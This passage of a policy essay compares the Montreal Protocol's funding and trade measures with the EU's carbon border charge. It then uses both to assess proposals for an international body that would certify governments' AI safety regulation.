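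Almost every country has now joined the treaty, so hardly any are left to bring a WTO case, and the lack of a challenge doesn't prove that the ban was lawful. However, many countries were still outside the treaty in the early 1990s, and they joined it even though they could have complained under the GATT instead.

### The suspicion about American chemical companies

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* that many Europeans doubted America's motives, suspecting that American companies had secretly developed substitutes for CFCs and wanted a treaty so that they could take over European export markets. The timing seemed to support this suspicion. In 1986 the American CFC industry's lobby group dropped its opposition to international limits. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, said substitutes could be on sale in about five years if regulation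 made them worth developing.

There was a more innocent commercial explanation for American companies' support for a worldwide rule. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and the companies feared that Congress would order further cuts at home while their European competitors carried on as before. A company in that position would want a worldwide rule even if it had no substitute ready, and DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s.

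Both sides also began by proposing rules that would require little change from them. The United States and its allies, which had already largely given up CFC aerosols, wanted a worldwide ban on them. The European Community, whose factories had plenty of spare capacity, wanted a limit on production capacity. The final agreement was stricter for both. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Each country could decide which uses and which chemicals to cut first, with each chemical weighted by the damage it did to ozone.

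Nobody had to settle what DuPont's motives were, because European companies could develop substitutes too. Britain's ICI was producing one of the main substitutes commercially by 1990, about as early as DuPont. The science had also become more alarming after British researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and West Germany was pressing its European partners for deep cuts. Europe might have agreed for these reasons alone, so the negotiations don't show how much the even-handed terms contributed.

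### Longer deadlines and a fund

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person got ten extra years to meet the limits. China and India still stayed out because they had contributed little to the damage and did not want to pay Western companies for the substitutes.

In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment, and would have spent $1 million on replacements anyway, the fund can pay the other $2 million. The fund's first budget for 1991 to 1993 was $160 million, with an increase to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by the end of 1992. Donors have since contributed more than $4 billion. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the spending, so the donors can't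 decide alone who gets help.

The Montreal Protocol has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Members are now also reducing hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. They agreed to do so at Kigali in 2016, and 176 have ratified the amendment.

Paying for it has become harder. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million was new money. allAfrica reports that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the package covers 41% to 57% of it. The previous package was just under $1 billion, according to IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges*. The secretariat calls the new funding adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) says many delegates thought it did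 not reflect countries' real needs. A government that accepted limits in return for help with the costs may be more reluctant to accept further limits.

### How the EU's carbon charge works

Steelworks and other heavy industry in the EU need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. If foreign competitors pay nothing, production may move abroad without reducing emissions. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) therefore makes importers pay for the emissions from making their goods. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have been liable since 1 January 2026, as C2ES's *Developments in Border Carbon Adjustments in the 119th Congress and Abroad* (2026) explains.

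In simplified form, the charge on a tonne of steel is:

$$\text{charge} = (E - F) \times P - A$$

Here *E* is the emissions from making the steel, *F* is the emissions for which EU producers still get free permits, *P* is the EU permit price, and *A* is any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. If the result is negative, the importer pays nothing.

On 12 August 2026 a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide cost about €82, according to S&P Global's *Brussels defends CBAM after US ambassador's protectionism claim* (2026). Suppose a foreign steelworks emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and its EU competitors get free permits for 1.4 tonnes. The importer pays for the other 0.6 tonnes, or €49 per tonne of steel. Once free permits end, which the EU plans for 2034, the importer would pay €164 at the same permit price. If the steelworks had already paid €29 per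 tonne of carbon dioxide at home, roughly the Californian price that day, the charge would fall to €106. If it instead emitted only 0.5 tonnes and paid no carbon price at home, the charge would be €41.

The formula doesn't include the steel's country of origin, but measuring emissions can be harder for some exporters than for others. American Action Forum's *Lessons From the EU CBAM* explains that American exporters can either measure their actual emissions, which is complex and costly, or use the EU's default figures and pay a premium. If the default, with its premium, is 2.2 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel and a company's true figure is 1.8, using the default would cost the company an extra €33 per tonne of steel. Measuring would save €3.3 million for a company that exports 100,000 tonnes, but only €6,600 for one that exports 200 tonnes, which may not cover an inspector's fee. Rooper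 (2026), in *Getting CBAM’s Emissions Measurement and Verification Right*, argues that the rules may "inadvertently" disadvantage carbon-efficient American firms.

### Who objects, and why

Russia began a WTO dispute in 2025 against both the charge and the EU's permit system, calling them "discriminatory".

India's objection is mainly about fairness between rich and poor countries. The climate treaties accept that rich countries, which caused most past emissions, should do more, but the EU's charge makes an Indian steelworks pay the same carbon price as a German one. This objection is serious, but it is different from an accusation of disguised protectionism, because a charge that treated every steelworks identically and protected nobody could still be too heavy a burden on poor countries.

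China had raised concerns at the WTO without filing a case. On 1 December 2026 its commerce ministry asked the public whether the charge and its planned expansion break treaties or discriminate against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on EU carbon border mechanism's impact on trade* (2026). In the full notice, which the state broadcaster CCTV News published in Chinese, the ministry also asked how it should remedy the harm. The replies, due by 31 December, will probably come mostly from exporters that have lost money, so they will be better evidence of cost than of discrimination.

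The American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, wrote in August that the EU's carbon border charge differed from American steel tariffs "in form but not in substance". Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026) reports that the US Trade Representative's office opened an inquiry in October into the charge, which American officials call a discriminatory trade rule. Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade* adds that the office was considering whether the charge and plans to widen it harm American producers.

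Puzder's comparison leaves out the fact that a steelworks can reduce the carbon charge by cutting its emissions, whereas an ordinary tariff stays the same however clean the steel is. Plans to widen the charge give him a better argument. At present, a European washing machine manufacturer pays more for steel because of the carbon price, while a foreign one can use cheaper steel and sell its machines in Europe without paying the charge. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would extend the charge to such goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *EU Carbon Border Tax May Be Expanded* puts the number of added goods at 180, while Yicai Global's *China Seeks Public Feedback on Impact of EU Expansion of Carbon Border* (2026) says it could be 417. The extension would close a real gap in the climate policy and also protect European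 manufacturers that do not have to buy carbon permits.

The Commission also proposed a decarbonisation fund for EU industry. The fund helps the climate if it pays for cleaner equipment, but if it refunds part of the carbon price to European producers while importers keep paying in full, the system would be hard to call even-handed. The ozone fund has never raised this doubt because it pays factories in developing countries.

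### What the EU has offered

The Commission replies that the charge "applies equally to all third countries based on verified embedded emissions". It has also made some concessions:

- Importers only had to report emissions for the first two years or so, and the charge rises gradually as free permits end.
- The EU has exempted anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year. This frees most importers from the paperwork but still covers about 99% of the emissions.
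- Draft rules would credit four kinds of foreign carbon price, including taxes on fuel, according to Fastmarkets' *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM*.
- In August 2025 the EU promised the United States "additional flexibilities" in how it runs the charge.

The first three are available to exporters everywhere, but the fourth was part of a trade deal with a country that had threatened tariffs. The EU has not given developing countries later deadlines or a dedicated fund, the two concessions that brought China and India into the ozone treaty.

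The EU's carbon border charge might still survive a challenge at the WTO. It is clearly linked to emissions, and the EU has negotiated on climate for decades, which should satisfy the duty to negotiate from the shrimp case. Its weak points are probably the default emissions figures and any aid that offsets what European producers pay.

Acting alone can also be faster, and it can encourage other governments to act. The EU could have waited many years for a worldwide carbon price. Its carbon charge on imports gives other governments a reason to introduce their own carbon price, because a Chinese steelworks that pays one in China owes less in Europe. China extended its permit system to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, though it had planned to expand the system long before the EU's charge. Similarly, during the ozone talks in 1987, members of the US Congress proposed restricting imports from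 countries that failed to control CFCs, which gave those countries another reason to prefer a treaty.

### A proposal to certify governments

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose enforcing AI safety through a treaty-like system. An International AI Organization would certify governments, not companies. To qualify, a government would have to adopt minimum safety rules and show that it could enforce them. The rules might include licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also withhold chips and other inputs from those countries.

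International bodies already do something similar for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that the number of airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft must explain part of the fall. They also report that the share of countries complying with the money-laundering standards rose from 36% to 76% in ten years. Compliance doesn't show that criminals launder less money, which they acknowledge is hard to measure.

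| | Ozone treaty | EU carbon charge | AI certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the rules | The members, now 198 | The EU | The new organisation, with national regulators |
| What an outsider loses | Trade in the chemicals and listed products | Part of its price advantage, if its goods are carbon-intensive | Sales of AI-related goods, and possibly access to chips |
| How a careful outsider keeps trading | Members can exempt a country that complies | Cleaner goods pay less | Its government has to get certified |
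| Help for poorer countries | Ten extra years and a fund | No extra time or dedicated fund | Shared inspectors and technical help |

The International AI Organization could certify only governments whose own laws enforce the trade ban. Each country would normally prefer that others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but under this condition, a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. However, if a country with a large market left the system, others might follow.

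Governing the organisation would be difficult because the leading AI countries are competing with each other, whereas nuclear powers generally agree that other countries shouldn't acquire nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced countries, while giving the rest a voice. They would also leave inspections of the leading companies to those companies' own governments, because international inspectors might pass trade secrets to rivals. That protects American developers from spying, but Chinese officials would have to rely on an American regulator to confirm that OpenAI was following the rules, and American officials would have to rely on a Chinese regulator for DeepSeek.

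China would have a weaker incentive to comply than countries had under the ozone treaty, which restored trade to those that complied. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, because existing export controls also depend on other considerations. China could then adopt every safety rule, obtain a certificate and still be refused the chips.

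### How certification would fare under the chapeau

Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, argue that these restrictions would be compatible with WTO law, citing the exceptions for health and security. They expect an agreed standard to make the necessity test easier to pass. Such a standard would help, but after the tuna ruling it would carry more weight if every WTO member could join the body that wrote it. Trager and colleagues, however, suggest that a small group of countries could start the system.

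The hardest case is a careful company in an uncertified country. If a Brazilian developer passed every safety test but Brazil had no certified regulator, other countries would refuse its model, just as the United States once refused turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries. Those countries could argue that, without a trustworthy regulator in Brazil, they may be unable to check that the developer protects its model from theft, or that it sells the same version it had tested. A panel would ask why the organisation couldn't inspect the company directly. Trager and colleagues would allow such inspections if the company's government requested them. Letting companies apply for themselves would make the rule fairer, but it would also give governments less reason to join.

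A ban on goods made with AI would be harder to defend than a ban on the AI itself. A car designed with help from an uncertified model may be as safe as any other. Refusing to import it would reduce the danger from the AI only by putting pressure on the exporting country's government. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers can't see which model an engineer consulted. The ozone treaty's members faced a similar problem with electronics that manufacturers had cleaned with CFCs but no longer contained any. In 1993 they decided that banning such products was not feasible.

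A poor country might also fail certification because it has no regulator, even if it has no AI developers to regulate. The shared inspectors would make this less likely, and a fund could pay the remaining costs. If 40 countries each built a $20 million testing laboratory, they would spend $800 million. Four regional laboratories at $60 million each would cost $240 million, which is much less than the ozone fund receives in three years.

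Extra time to comply is riskier for AI than it was for CFCs. Developing countries used relatively little of the chemicals, so a ten-year delay did limited damage. But a company could rent a data centre in an exempt country and train a dangerous model there within months. A safer treaty would give developing countries several extra years to build a regulator, while applying the rules for the most powerful models everywhere from the start. Most developing countries would lose nothing immediately, because nobody trains such models there.

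### Later proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. A network of AI safety institutes would supervise audits and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would give outsiders more assurance than Trager and colleagues' plan, but only if the leading countries let the network stop their own companies.

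The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for the United Nations to have a central role. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of Trager's co-authors, led the work, and most of the contributors were Chinese. The report supports stronger global governance but criticises export controls, saying that some countries use "technology control" as a guise for pursuing strategic advantage. It therefore treats one of the tools that would enforce the 2023 plan as an obstacle to cooperation. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal of September 2026, which asked UN members to consider a new institution, suggests there is some support for a global body, but it is much less clear how many supporters of such a body would accept trade restrictions.

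### Why AI is harder than ozone

In the 1980s a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the chemicals were a minor part of their business, accounting for roughly 2% of sales at DuPont. DuPont could give them up and sell substitutes to the same customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to fall back on, and no harmless substitute does everything a powerful AI model does.

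Countries also had less to gain from holding out. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if nobody else took part. An AI leader that slows down alone may expect to lose money and military advantage, so it would need much more confidence that its rivals were slowing down too.

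That confidence is harder to get with AI. Scientists can measure ozone-depleting chemicals in the air, whatever a government reports. They have found more of one greenhouse gas, HFC-23, than countries' reports can explain, and in November the treaty's members asked for further analysis. Such measurements don't always show who is responsible, but they show that something is wrong. Air measurements can't detect an AI model, but large training runs need thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so inspectors could count those instead. However, better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed, and a data centre can do harmless work one week and train a dangerous model the next.

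The ozone model would therefore suit some AI rules better than others. A ban on selling models that help people make pathogens looks fairly promising. No government wants its enemies or terrorists to have that help, developers would lose few customers, and an importing country could test a model itself. A limit on the speed of AI development has none of these advantages. The countries furthest ahead would give up the most, and the others would have to trust that they had slowed down.
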